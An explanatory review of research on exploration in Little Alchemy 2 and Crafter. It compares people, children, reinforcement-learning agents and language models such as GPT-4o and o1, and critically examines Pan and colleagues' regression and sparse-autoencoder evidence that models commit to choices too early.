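Brändle and colleagues say that players resorted to simpler strategies when the game lost its meaning. However, the uncertainty weight was 0.09 in both games, so players did not rely more on uncertainty. They seem to have kept the same weak preference for little-used elements and lost the ability to use more sophisticated strategies.

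Payment complicates the comparison with the original game. Players who earn 10 cents per discovery and can play for two hours have a financial reason to make productive elements early, so the empowerment weight in Tiny Alchemy may not reflect curiosity. Brändle and colleagues take the similar results from paid and unpaid players as a sign that both groups explore in much the same way. They also note that without an unpaid version of the meaningless game, they could not tell how payment affects people who have no knowledge to draw on.

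### Children and adults

*Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* (Brändle, Kessler and colleagues, 2024) compared adults with children in Little Alchemy. Children were less likely to use empowerment and relied more on uncertainty, and the gap narrowed with age. This may be because adults have had longer to learn what people, plants and tools are good for.

According to the study, children use a different strategy, and a follow-up experiment ruled out the obvious alternative explanation that they know less about which things combine. The conference proceedings contain only a one-paragraph abstract, which gives the direction of the result but no ages, sample sizes or weights, and does not describe the follow-up.

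Earlier research makes that direction plausible. Meder, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that random exploration declines strongly as children get older, but even the youngest children in their study also deliberately sought uncertain options.

Children do respond to some forms of empowerment. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, report that both children and adults are sensitive to how much control they have when they experiment with something to learn how it works. This control is closer to the information-theoretic meaning of empowerment than to the count used in Little Alchemy. A child may notice which actions have reliable effects without planning which element will be most useful later.

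### People and trained agents in Crafter

The information-theoretic measure can also be applied to people playing a more open-ended game. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The player walks around a grid, finds food and water, fights off monsters and gathers materials for tools. As in Little Alchemy, some discoveries make others possible. For instance, the player must make a wooden pickaxe before mining coal.

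The researchers let 24 adults and 26 children aged eight and over play for up to 20 minutes without a goal or a score. They compared these players with agents that learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. These agents were not language models and started with no knowledge of the world. One kind earned rewards for reaching a wide variety of states, another for finding new information, and a third for making progress in the game. A fourth kind acted at random. No agent was rewarded for empowerment, because calculating it at that scale would have taken too much computation.

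Adults explored further than both kinds of curiosity-driven agent on every measure, although each agent had a million steps of practice and the average adult took only about 2,700 actions. Children did about as well as the information-seeking agents but covered more of the map. People had the advantage of knowing what trees and pickaxes are, even if they had never seen Crafter.

Lidayan and colleagues then measured how much entropy, information gain and empowerment each player had achieved. Entropy is high when a player has spread their time over many different states. Information gain depends on how often a player has already tried an action in a given state, so it is the closest of the three to the uncertainty score in Little Alchemy.

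Their measure of empowerment differs from the one used for Little Alchemy. It measures how well a player's action determines the next state, instead of counting the products of an element. The researchers calculate it from the player's own record of actions and results, whereas Brändle and colleagues used the recipes and a network's predictions. An action that the player has never tried in a state counts as having an unpredictable result, so a player who has learned that hitting a tree gives wood has more measured empowerment at that tree than one who hasn't tried. The researchers then add up the empowerment of every state to get a total for each player. The total reflects how much control the player has experienced, but not whether the player chose actions in order to gain control.

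Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be the main objective early in exploration, when there are many new states to see, and that empowerment becomes a better guide later.

The formulas alone might produce much of this pattern. If a player divides their time evenly among n states, entropy is log₂ n. Going from four states to eight adds one bit, but going from 100 to 104 adds only about 0.06 bits, so the curve flattens as the number of states grows. Total empowerment is a sum, so each state the player learns to control adds its own amount, regardless of how many came before. The trained agents showed the same two curves, although none of them was rewarded for empowerment, and the agents that sought information finished with more empowerment than the children. A steady rise in empowerment is therefore poor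 evidence that people switch from seeking variety to seeking control.

The study also found that both adults and children with higher empowerment made more progress in the game. Some of this link follows from how progress and empowerment are defined. Progress in Crafter consists of changes that the player can control, and each new tool or material changes the inventory, which creates new states whose empowerment is added to the total. Entropy and information gain also tracked adults' progress. The preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), had reported that only entropy and empowerment did so consistently. The published version also finds a link with information gain, though only for adults, so the contrast between empowerment and something like uncertainty is weaker than it first appeared.

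Children gained information about as fast as adults but achieved less with it. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children try as many things as adults but have worse expectations about what will work. The follow-up experiment with children in Little Alchemy instead suggested a difference in strategy rather than knowledge. The two games may place different demands on children, and neither study establishes which explanation is right.

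There is also weak evidence from Crafter that goals matter. The researchers transcribed what players said to themselves during the game, and ten of the children said enough to analyse. Those who more often voiced a goal, such as needing to get some wood, reached more of the game's milestones (a correlation of 0.80). The sample is very small, and children who were already doing well may have had more goals to talk about. But if the link is real, some of what looks like a general drive for empowerment could come from players pursuing one specific goal at a time.

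## How well do language models play, and which strategy do their choices fit?

The standard models, GPT-4o and two Llama models, found fewer elements than people did, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1 found more. Pan and colleagues report that the standard models' choices are almost unrelated to empowerment. The finding that the standard models did poorly holds despite the weaknesses in the study's design. The size of o1's lead over people is much less certain, and the claim that standard models rely on uncertainty is doubtful.

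### How the models played

On every trial, Pan and colleagues gave the model a prompt with the rules, the current inventory and the history of past trials. The model had to reply with two elements joined by a plus sign. If it tried "city + water" and failed, the next prompt contained the same inventory and one more line of history. By the last trial, the history contained 499 attempts.

An earlier study, *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), used a similar prompt in its own text version of the game. The prompt listed the inventory, the attempts that had produced a new item and those that had not. Some tasks also named a target item to make, whereas Pan and colleagues never set a target.

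Models have an advantage over people because their prompts include a written record of past attempts. A person has to remember that combining smoke with obsidian failed an hour ago, but a model can find the failure in its prompt. On the other hand, the reply format prevented standard models, though not reasoning models, from working anything out in writing before they answered.

Each game lasted 500 trials. The standard models played five games at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 20 games per model. Because o1's temperature is fixed at 1, it played only five games.

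### How many elements they found

| Player | Trials | Average elements found | Trials that added an element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500 | 9 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 35 | 7% |
| People | up to 500 | 42 | at least 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 500 | 85 | 17% |
| o1 | 500 | 177 | 35% |

Each percentage is the average score divided by the number of trials. If the scores include the four starting elements, the true percentages are slightly lower. The percentage for people depends on an estimate of how long they played, which the next part explains.

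Llama 3.1 8B did very badly, averaging nine elements after 500 trials. A player who tried each of the ten starting pairs once would make ten new elements in ten trials.

The Llama model with 70 billion adjustable parameters did significantly better than the one with 8 billion, and GPT-4o did slightly better than the larger Llama. Pan and colleagues conclude that performance improves with size. The comparison between the two Llama models supports this, since they differ mainly in size. GPT-4o is weaker evidence because it comes from another company and differs in many other ways.

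The standard models' averages probably pool all four temperatures. Pan and colleagues report p = 0.003 for the difference between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which fits a comparison of 20 games per model. With five games each, the same difference would give a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02. If the averages are pooled, GPT-4o's average of 35 includes games at low temperatures, where it played worse. All of o1's games were at temperature 1. At its best setting, GPT-4o may come close to people's raw score. In a separate test at temperature 1, it averaged 43 with a more detailed prompt, which was not significantly better than with its usual prompt.

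Although o1 played only five games, its lead over the human average is too large to be explained by sampling chance. The difference is 135 elements and its t value (the difference divided by its standard error) is 9.71, so the standard error is about 14. Almost all of that error must come from o1's five games, because an average over 29,493 people is very precise. This gives a 95% confidence interval for o1's average of about 138 to 216 elements.

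Each standard model's 20 games also provide less evidence than 20 independent games would. Five of them were played at temperature 0, where a model's replies are nearly deterministic, so those five may be nearly identical.

### Was the comparison with people fair?

People and models played games of very different lengths. People could stop when they liked. They played about 159 trials on average, and 90% played fewer than 500. Their score of 42 counts what they had found by trial 500, or when they quit, if that was sooner.

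Brändle and colleagues' data include 563 people who played more than 1,000 trials, including 16 who played more than 10,000. Cutting just those games off at 500 trials removes more than 425,000 trials, so the shortened games average fewer than 145 trials. The typical model therefore had more than three times as many trials as the typical person.

The difference in trial counts strengthens the evidence that standard models play worse than people. GPT-4o found 35 elements in 500 trials, while people found 42 in fewer than 145. Because an inventory never shrinks, GPT-4o cannot have averaged more than 35 at trial 145, and the gap at that point was probably much wider than seven elements.

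Repeated trials may be counted for the models but not for people. Pan and colleagues report 4,691,033 human trials, the same number that Brändle and colleagues had left after removing repeats. If Pan and colleagues used those cleaned records, a person's 145 trials are 145 different pairs, while a model's 500 trials include every repeat. People would then have made more attempts than the records show, but they would have matched the models' 500 only if about seven in ten of their attempts were repeats.

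Differences in game length exaggerate o1's lead over people. o1 always played to the end, but the human average gives full weight to someone who quit after 60 trials. The gap is smaller when measured by the share of trials that added an element, which was 35% for o1 and at least 29% for people. However, this measure understates o1's advantage, because the game gets harder as the inventory grows. People made most of their trials in the easy early part, while o1 kept up its rate for much longer.

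It would be better to compare o1 only with the roughly 2,900 people who made at least 500 trials. But people are more likely to continue after making productive elements, so those still playing at trial 500 have probably done better than average.

Paid players of Tiny Alchemy, which is smaller than Little Alchemy 2 and has different recipes, averaged 466 trials and found 89 elements. This gives another rough guide to how people would do in a full-length game of Little Alchemy 2. If they found about 89 elements there too, o1 would have found about twice as many as people did, instead of four times as many. GPT-4o would be much further behind people than its 35 elements against their 42 suggests.

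DeepSeek-R1's position would change most. Its average of 85 is twice the human average, yet Pan and colleagues describe its performance as near human level. That description may be more accurate than the raw averages. In one game they examine in detail, DeepSeek-R1 had found 48 elements by trial 200, while the average person found 51 in about 159 trials.

o1 very probably plays better than an ordinary volunteer, even allowing for the extra trials. Its score can't show whether it does so by exploring well or partly by remembering the recipes.

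### What the models did with their trials

Pan and colleagues sorted every trial into one of five kinds:

- a new pair that produces a new element
- a new pair that does not
- a repeat of a pair that failed before
- a repeat of a pair that worked before
- an invalid move, which names an element the player does not have

Pan and colleagues count a new combination as failed if it generates no new element, even when the game has a recipe for it. For example, if a player who already has air combines fire with mist for the first time, the pair only makes air again, so it counts as a failure. The category therefore mixes pairs that make no sense with sensible pairs whose result the player already had.

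o1 made more successful new pairs than the other players and mostly avoided repeating pairs, whether they had worked or failed. DeepSeek-R1 repeated itself less than the standard models did, but more of its new pairs failed than o1's or people's. It seems to have used its record of past trials well but to have been worse than o1 and people at guessing which untried pairs would work.

The standard models often repeated pairs that had already failed, even though the prompt included a record of those failures. These repeats wasted trials, because the same pair always gives the same result in this game.

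The great majority of Llama 3.1 8B's 500 trials must have been repeats or invalid moves. Its score of nine elements allows only 45 different pairs, or 91 pairs from 13 elements if the score leaves out the four starting ones.

People cannot serve as a standard for how often a good player repeats a pair. If Pan and colleagues used the cleaned records, people's share of repeats is zero because Brändle and colleagues had deleted the repeats. Players presumably forget what they have tried and sometimes try it again. Models can still be compared with each other on repeats, since every model's record includes them.

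### What a higher temperature changes

At temperature 0, a language model almost always gives its most probable reply. After a failed trial, the next prompt differs from the last only by one added line of history. Unless that line changes the most probable reply, the model will suggest the same pair again, and it can do this many times in a row. At higher temperatures, it sometimes gives a less probable reply, which is one way to end the repetition.

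This agrees with what Pan and colleagues found. As the temperature rose, the larger standard models repeated fewer failed pairs and tried more new ones, but most of the additional new pairs also failed. All three standard models scored best at temperature 1, and the improvement was moderate (coefficient 0.124, p < 0.001). If Pan and colleagues modelled the number of elements on a logarithmic scale, as researchers often do with counts, this coefficient means about 13% more elements at temperature 1 than at temperature 0, or about four more for a model that found 33 at temperature 0.

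A one-unit rise in temperature added 2.911 to the uncertainty weight in the regression (p < 0.001). It added 0.196 to the empowerment weight, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.286).

Temperature has a large effect on how strongly choices favor uncertain elements. After 100 trials, an element the player has never used has an uncertainty score of 2.15, and one used three times has a score of 1.07. If the regression used these scores without rescaling, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of choosing the unused element over the one used three times by about 23.

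The effect on empowerment could be a modest increase, although Pan and colleagues write that it "remains unaffected". Their reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.56. This interval excludes any effect close to the change in the uncertainty weight, but the two are comparable only if the scores have similar scales.

Pan and colleagues conclude that higher temperatures increase the use of uncertainty-driven strategies but don't affect the use of empowerment. But we would also expect all of these results if a higher temperature only made choices more random. Suppose a player has 35 elements, has tried 100 of the 630 possible pairs and now starts choosing pairs at random. About 84% of its choices will be new pairs, and most will fail, because most pairs in the game do. Random choice also raises an uncertainty weight that repetition has made negative, but it would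 not make the player prefer productive elements.

This is the simpler explanation, because temperature controls randomness. A regression would be evidence of more than randomness only if it showed that models at high temperature favour little-used elements more than a random player with the same inventory would.

### The fitted weights

Pan and colleagues plot the weights for each model and for people but give no table of values. Most models have empowerment weights near zero, significantly below people's. The exception is o1, which has a higher empowerment weight than people and the highest uncertainty weight of any player, people included.

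The weights DeepSeek-R1 gives to uncertainty and empowerment remain unclear. The preprint by Pan and colleagues, last revised in May 2025, describes the model's use of both as "stronger/weaker", apparently an editing mistake. They add that the weights reflect its weaker performance compared with o1, which suggests that at least one weight is lower than o1's, but not which one. The model's moves don't show which either, because new pairs that fail could come from seeking little-used elements, from poor guesses about what will work, or from both.

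A near-zero empowerment weight is a more serious failing than a lack of foresight, because even a player who only wanted the next combination to work would tend to get a positive weight. The regression scores each ingredient by how much it can help to make, and such a player would use "human" more often than "alien", for instance, because "human" is part of many more working pairs.

The standard models therefore seem to lack even the preference that would come from seeking immediate success, which is consistent with how rarely their trials succeeded. Because 93% of GPT-4o's trials added nothing, it is hard to conclude that the model fails to plan ahead.

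The same reasoning weakens the case for foresight in o1. Pan and colleagues describe its high empowerment weight as "a human-like strategy of focusing on actions that expand future possibilities". But a player who knew very well which pairs work would also get a high weight, whether or not it considered future possibilities. People's empowerment weight shrank considerably when Brändle and colleagues accounted for the chance of success. Pan and colleagues' regression has no term for that chance, so o1's weight corresponds to the larger human weight from before that adjustment, which doesn't separate empowerment from the chance of success.

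Pan and colleagues raised the scores of ingredients that had worked. They did this about 177 times in an average game by o1 and about 35 times in one by GPT-4o, so a habit of returning to proven ingredients could further increase o1's weight.

Models that played poorly may also have had less chance to show a preference. Llama 3.1 8B's weight can only reflect choices among the handful of elements it found. If a model never makes "life" or "human", its choices can't show whether it would have favoured them.

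### Do standard models rely on uncertainty?

At its weakest, the claim is that uncertainty predicts a standard model's choices better than empowerment does. With empowerment weights close to zero, any clearly positive uncertainty weight would make this true.

Standard models lack the preference for productive elements that o1 and people show. This sets them apart from o1 more clearly than their interest in little-used elements does. Too much of that interest is not what limits them, since o1 has a higher uncertainty weight than any standard model and found five times as many elements as GPT-4o. Pan and colleagues encourage the opposite reading when they write that the models "heavily rely on uncertainty-driven strategies" which fail to support long-term success.

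The results for o1 suggest that GPT-4o would do better if it kept its current weight on uncertainty and also took into account which elements are useful. A designer could try reducing the weight on uncertainty if too much of it were the problem.

The models' behaviour casts doubt even on the weaker claim. A player that strictly followed the uncertainty score might occasionally repeat a failed pair, but over a long game it would use all its elements about equally often, rather than using the same two on trial after trial and leaving others unused.

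A model stuck on a few failed pairs avoids little-used elements, so its uncertainty weight should be negative. Negative weights are likely at low temperatures because the temperature effect is so large. If the weight rises by 2.911 between temperature 0 and temperature 1, any model with a weight below 2.911 at temperature 1 would have a negative weight at temperature 0. Such a model would avoid little-used elements at temperature 0 and favour them at temperature 1, so it would be odd to call either preference its strategy.

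A positive weight at high temperature is not conclusive either. Brändle and colleagues' method could not fully separate uncertainty-driven exploration from random exploration, and Pan and colleagues' method has a similar problem because uncertainty-driven and random players both spread their choices widely.

Random choice alone would bring the weight only to about zero. Another habit, such as trying whatever the player has just made, could raise it further. Unused elements have the highest uncertainty scores, so a model with this habit would appear to seek uncertainty. People strongly favour elements they have used recently, but Pan and colleagues did not include recency in their regression, so they cannot distinguish a preference for the latest element from a preference for little-used ones.

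A habit like that may also explain part of o1's high uncertainty weight. In an average game, o1 finds a new element about every three trials. It makes 1,000 element choices in 500 trials, so it uses each element it finds fewer than six times on average, compared with about 29 times for GPT-4o and about 111 for Llama 3.1 8B. A player who discovers elements that quickly always has unused ones to try, and trying them looks like uncertainty-driven exploration. The high weight could therefore be a result of o1's success as well as a cause of it.

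Repeated combinations also complicate the comparison between the models' uncertainty weights and people's. The cleaned human records count each pair of elements only once per person, which limits how often any element appears, while the models' records include repeats. Deleting people's repeats probably makes them seem to favor little-used elements more than they did, and keeping the models' repeats makes the models seem to favor those elements less. This matters least for o1, which seldom repeated a pair.

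The evidence fits a simpler account, in which the standard models repeat themselves at low temperatures, choose more randomly at higher ones, and show little preference at any temperature for elements that are likely to be useful. Some may also have a real preference for elements they have used little, but these weights do not establish that.

### Older models and related tasks

Pan and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the December 2024 version of o1, and added DeepSeek-R1 soon after its release in January 2025. These models' scores are a poor guide to what later models can do. GPT-4o and o1 were released by the same company in the same year, and the gap between their scores shows how quickly such results can go out of date.

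More recent studies have used similar games for other purposes. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) uses simulated agents that approximate human decisions in Little Alchemy 2 to study how groups should share discoveries. In *Connect the Dots* (2026), language models play an alchemy game with a set target and element names that give no clue to the recipes. Scores from these tasks can't be compared with Pan and colleagues' scores, because sharing, targets and meaningless names each change what a player has to do.

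Results from other exploration tasks are mixed. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* made exploration the only objective, as Little Alchemy 2 in effect does, and found that most models struggled to explore enough of their environment. However, *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) found that language models help explore a large set of options when the options have meaning, by suggesting good candidates to try.

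GPT-4o scored low in Little Alchemy 2 even though the game has that kind of option. Playing well takes more than suggesting a few good candidates, because the model has to make 500 choices in a row while keeping track of everything it has already tried. GPT-4o might be able to name ten sensible partners for clay and still play badly if it kept suggesting the same one.

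## Do models settle on a choice before they have weighed its future value?

Pan and colleagues argue that standard models make a choice before empowerment can affect it. In the two Llama models they examined, signals of uncertainty and of the coming choice peak in earlier layers than signals of empowerment. But a signal that predicts a choice doesn't show when the model made it, and one of their experiments suggests that the choice is not yet settled 90% of the way through the larger model.

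### Two meanings of "thinking too fast"

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes the text through a fixed series of layers, 80 in Llama 3.1 70B and 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. A model could therefore think too fast by fixing its choice in the early layers, so that the later layers can't change it, or by writing little reasoning before it answers.

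The amount of reasoning a model writes does not reliably show when it settled on a choice. A model that immediately replies "life + clay" has written no reasoning, but it may have needed all 80 layers to choose "life". Another model may write a page of reasoning after its answer is already settled. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports something like the second case in a small model, Qwen3-4B. The paper used the model's own probabilities to score each possible answer at successive points in its text, and found that the model's preference could become stable before the answer appeared.

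Pan and colleagues use both meanings in the abstract of their published paper. They write that GPT-4o reasons quickly and in little detail, and also that the order of processing across layers causes models "to think too fast and make premature decisions". The evidence for the two claims comes from different models, since the layer analysis covers only the two Llamas.

The claim about layers is more surprising, because it would mean that a model computes which elements are useful and then cannot use the result.

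### Searching a layer for uncertainty and empowerment

Each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, 8,192 in the 70B model and 4,096 in the 8B. A single number rarely has a recognisable meaning, because the model spreads each piece of information over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses the list as the activity of a set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for one thing, such as "this word names an animal".

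If x is the layer's list of numbers, the autoencoder that Pan and colleagues used computes

z = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = Wᵀz + c

where z is the activity of the units and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. Training adjusts W, b and c to minimise

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ zⱼ‖wⱼ‖

The first part penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so the network learns to rebuild x with as little activity as possible. The constant λ sets the balance between the two penalties.

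The researchers trained a separate autoencoder on the model's activity in each layer for the elements available on each trial. In each layer, they looked for the unit whose activity correlated best with the elements' uncertainty scores and the unit whose activity correlated best with their empowerment scores. They also ran a logistic regression for every unit to test how well that unit's activity predicted whether the model would choose an element. They then compared the best units across layers.

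| Strongest signal of | Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | layer 2 (r = 0.73) | layer 7 |
| Choice | layer 1 (weight 1.08) | layer 15 |
| Empowerment | layer 72 (r = 0.55) | layer 22 |

In the 70B model, the best unit for uncertainty accounts for about 53% of the variation in the uncertainty scores (0.73² ≈ 0.53), and the best unit for empowerment accounts for about 30%. The model therefore seems to hold some information about how useful elements are, even though its choices hardly reflect it.

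Pan and colleagues describe the 8B result as similar to the 70B result. Empowerment peaks last in both models, but the choice signal peaks 1% of the way through the 70B model and almost halfway through the 8B. In the 70B model, the choice signal also peaks one layer before uncertainty. If that peak marked when the model decides, the 70B model would have decided before either uncertainty or empowerment could influence it, which contradicts the claim that uncertainty drives its choices.

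### Why uncertainty would peak first in any player

A model can count an element's earlier uses through the simple operation of matching a word in the prompt with its other occurrences. Judging empowerment requires knowing what the word means. We would therefore expect a model to finish counting in an earlier layer, however well it plays.

The order of the peaks would explain bad play only if models that play well had a different order, or an earlier peak for empowerment. The analysis doesn't cover o1 or DeepSeek-R1, the two models that played best in the study. OpenAI keeps o1's internal activity private, but researchers could run the same analysis on DeepSeek-R1, which is open. If its empowerment signal also peaked 90% of the way through the model, a late peak could not explain why Llama plays worse.

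A peak also doesn't show when a signal first appears. The correlation with empowerment might reach 0.50 in layer 20 and rise only to 0.55 by layer 72, so most of the information would have been available 52 layers before the peak. A model may also represent empowerment early on but spread it over many units, which the search for a single best unit would miss. A better test would predict empowerment from all of a layer's units and find the first layer where the prediction works on elements left out of the training.

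The order of the prompt also makes the uncertainty signal in layer 2 puzzling. The prompt gives the rules first, then the inventory, then the history of past trials. In models like Llama, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the researchers measured the activity for smoke where the inventory lists it, that activity cannot reflect how often the model has used smoke, because the history comes later.

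The unit in layer 2 could still track something that correlates with how many times an element has been used. If the inventory lists elements in order of discovery, beginning with the four starting elements, those nearer the top have had more time to be used, so position in the list would predict uncertainty quite well. The word itself would also predict it if the model keeps returning to water and fire. Both position and the word are available in the earliest layers. Pan and colleagues don't say where in the prompt they read each element's activity, so it is unclear whether the unit tracks uncertainty, position or the word.

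### Predicting a choice and making it

The same problem affects the choice signal more seriously. In an average game, Llama 3.1 70B used each of its 25 elements about 40 times. If a model repeatedly chooses water, any unit that responds to the word "water" will predict its choices. Layer 1 certainly has information about which word it is processing, so it could predict the model's choices even if the model doesn't make them there.

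The decision also has to take effect later in the text than the inventory. The model chooses an element after reading the whole prompt, just before it writes the first name. It then runs through all its layers again for each further token, including those that name the second element. A signal at the elements' positions in the inventory describes the options, so finding out when the choice is fixed requires looking at the point where the model writes its answer.

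Another weakness of the choice signal is that the researchers report it as regression weights, which depend on the scale of each unit's activity. The correlations they report for uncertainty and empowerment don't. If two units predict the choice equally well, the one whose activity varies less gets the larger weight. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, so activity can grow from one layer to the next. The researchers don't mention putting all the units on a common scale. If they didn't, the largest weight could appear in layer 1 partly because the numbers there are small.

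### The best of thousands of units

The autoencoders for the 70B model have 8,192 units per layer, or 655,360 over all 80 layers. When researchers search that many units for the best match, they will find a fairly good one even if no unit is related to what they are looking for.

How strongly the best unit correlates with empowerment by chance depends on the amount of independent data. An element's empowerment score is mostly a fixed property of the element, so 300 trials with clay in the inventory provide little more information than one. The effective sample size is closer to the number of different elements. If the data covered 50 elements, and the units were unrelated to empowerment and to each other, the best of 8,192 units would typically have a correlation of about 0.5 by chance. With 500 elements, this would fall to about 0.17.

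Pan and colleagues don't say how many different elements their data cover. It probably wasn't hundreds, because the average was 25 per game, and different games start from the same four elements and share many of the early discoveries. This calculation is rough, because overlap between real units lowers the figure and the search over 80 layers raises it. Still, it shows that 0.55 could be much less impressive than it looks. The 8B model found only nine elements in an average game, so the evidence for its empowerment signal is even weaker.

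The correlation of 0.73 for uncertainty is safer, since an element's uncertainty changes during a game and each trial adds some information.

The researchers could check this result by shuffling the empowerment scores among the elements, so that alien might get the score for human, and repeating the whole search. If the shuffled scores often produced a best unit with a correlation near 0.5, the original result would be weak evidence. The same check would show whether the peak at layer 72 is higher than chance variation between layers would produce.

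The autoencoders may also have separated the information poorly. Pan and colleagues gave them only as many units as the layer has numbers, whereas researchers usually use many more. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, used related networks with up to 98,304 units for a layer of 2,304 numbers. Pan and colleagues also set the penalty weight λ to 0.000001, because larger values made the reconstruction much worse. With so few units and such a light penalty, training does little to make the units represent separate things, so a unit that tracks uncertainty may also carry a lot of other information.

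### What happens when researchers silence a unit

Correlations can't show whether a model uses a signal, so Pan and colleagues also set the activity of the best unit to zero and had the model play again.

In the 70B model, silencing the empowerment unit lowered the regression weight for empowerment. Silencing the uncertainty unit made most of the model's moves invalid, which left too few valid trials to run the regression.

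In the 8B model, by contrast, silencing the empowerment unit hardly changed the regression weights and lowered the score only slightly. Silencing the uncertainty unit greatly reduced both the uncertainty weight and the number of elements the model found.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the two units in the 70B model have causal control over its strategies. For uncertainty, however, the invalid moves, in which the model names elements it doesn't have, suggest that it has lost track of the game. A player who had only stopped caring which elements were little used would choose differently, but still from its inventory. The researchers partly acknowledge this when they write that the early layer is critical for understanding the task's context and history.

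We would expect interference in layer 2 to cause general damage. According to research summarised in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), the first layers of a language model put words together from their tokens. Damage at that stage could leave a model unable to recognise the names in its own inventory. An early change also passes through more layers, which can magnify it. When Jacopin inserted a signal for a rhyme into Gemma 2 2B, a model with 26 layers, the probability of the target word rose by a factor of 160,000 at layer 16 but only 610 at layer 25. Silencing a unit in layer 2 and another in layer 72 is therefore not a fair comparison of how much they matter unless the experiment also silences other, equally active units chosen at random from the same layers and checks whether the model plays any better.

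The 8B result is better evidence about uncertainty, because the model still made enough valid moves for a regression. But its score fell too, and a damaged model that repeats itself more would also have a lower uncertainty weight.

The empowerment result in the 70B model is harder to dismiss as damage, because the model's play did not collapse when that unit was silenced. The result is also hard to reconcile with early commitment. If the model had fixed its choice by layer 2, silencing a unit in layer 72 could not change which elements it prefers. So if silencing the unit really reduced the model's preference for productive elements, the choice was still open at layer 72 and empowerment was influencing it.

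The effect could have been small or due to chance, as the model's empowerment weight was close to zero to begin with and had little room to fall. If so, there is no evidence that the model uses the unit at all, and the late peak is only a correlation. The claims that the unit controls behaviour and that it arrives too late to matter cannot both be fully true. At most, the experiment supports the claim that empowerment arrives late enough to have only a weak influence.

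Pan and colleagues also tried to improve play by changing how active the units were, but no setting helped. Multiplying the empowerment unit's activity by 1.5 left the 70B model's score close to the original, and the other settings lowered it. This result fits their account, since a stronger signal in layer 72 would still come late, but it fits equally well if the unit only happens to correlate with empowerment.

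### When answers settle in other studies

Several other studies have examined when a model's answer becomes fixed. Many use the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied it to four models answering multiple-choice questions, including the same version of Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the layer where the model's eventual answer makes its biggest jump up the ranking of options. In Llama, this was layer 18 of 32 for three sets of questions and layer 23 for the fourth. Before that layer, the top-ranked option was right about as often as a random guess. On one set of science questions, accuracy was 28% before the jump, averaged 59% from layer 18 onwards, and reached 74% at the final layer.

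"Hard decision" is a slightly strong term for this, at least in Llama. At layer 18, the eventual answer had an average rank of 1.42 on those questions, so it often did not yet rank first. The rise from 59% to 74% also shows that later layers still improve many answers.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found a similar split between earlier and later layers in four models, one of them Llama 3 8B. They used a refined version of the lens that learns to translate each layer's activity into the form that the final step takes as input. The permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the layers, and the models chose between them in the second half. Guesses read from the first layer were mostly very common words, and later layers changed about 80% of them. When the first layer's guess was a rarer word, later layers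 almost always changed it.

They backed this up with an intervention. While a model was answering a multiple-choice question, they replaced its activity at the point of answering with activity from a different task, in which it had to label a sentence as positive or negative. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The early-layer activity therefore hadn't yet determined even what kind of answer the model would give.

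None of these results fits a choice made in layer 1 of 80. They fit better with the 8B model's pattern in Little Alchemy 2, where the choice signal peaks at layer 15 and empowerment at layer 22. A model that starts to favour one option around layer 18 may give less weight to information that appears at layer 22. That would be a milder form of early commitment, because the model could still use the late information.

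The comparison is limited because picking a letter in a quiz isn't the same as picking an element from an inventory, and neither study tested a 70B model on these questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that the logit lens can miss a decision that an early layer stores in a form the final step can't read, and that the method shows correlation, not cause.

Jacopin's experiments on rhyming and recalling facts provide some support for the idea that models don't revise an early commitment. Small models settled on an answer and no later layer corrected it, even when it was wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, though, the rhyming words appeared only at layer 14 of 26, about halfway through, and then persisted to the end. Jacopin had also claimed that such commitment needs more than 16 layers, but in July 2026 he downgraded this to a hypothesis based on two models.

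### Is writing one token at a time to blame?

Pan and colleagues attribute the problem largely to language models generating text one token at a time. But o1 and DeepSeek-R1 also generate text this way, and they found more elements than people did, so token-by-token generation alone cannot explain the standard models' difficulty.

Writing one token at a time doesn't prevent a model from looking ahead, either. Jacopin recounts that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse, researchers at Anthropic found signals for possible rhyme words active at the end of one line, before the model had written any of the next. By changing those signals, they could change how the next line ended. When Jacopin looked for the same thing in two small open models, he could redirect the rhyme by intervening just before the model wrote the rhyming word, but the same intervention at the line break had no effect.

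A narrower explanation, that the trouble comes from answering in a single pass, is more plausible. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so whatever the 70B model works out in layer 72 can affect only the eight layers that remain. If the model writes its conclusion down, the next pass can use it from layer 1. On this view, a model can get around the problem by writing out its reasoning before it answers. But this can't be the full explanation, because asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not significantly improve its score.

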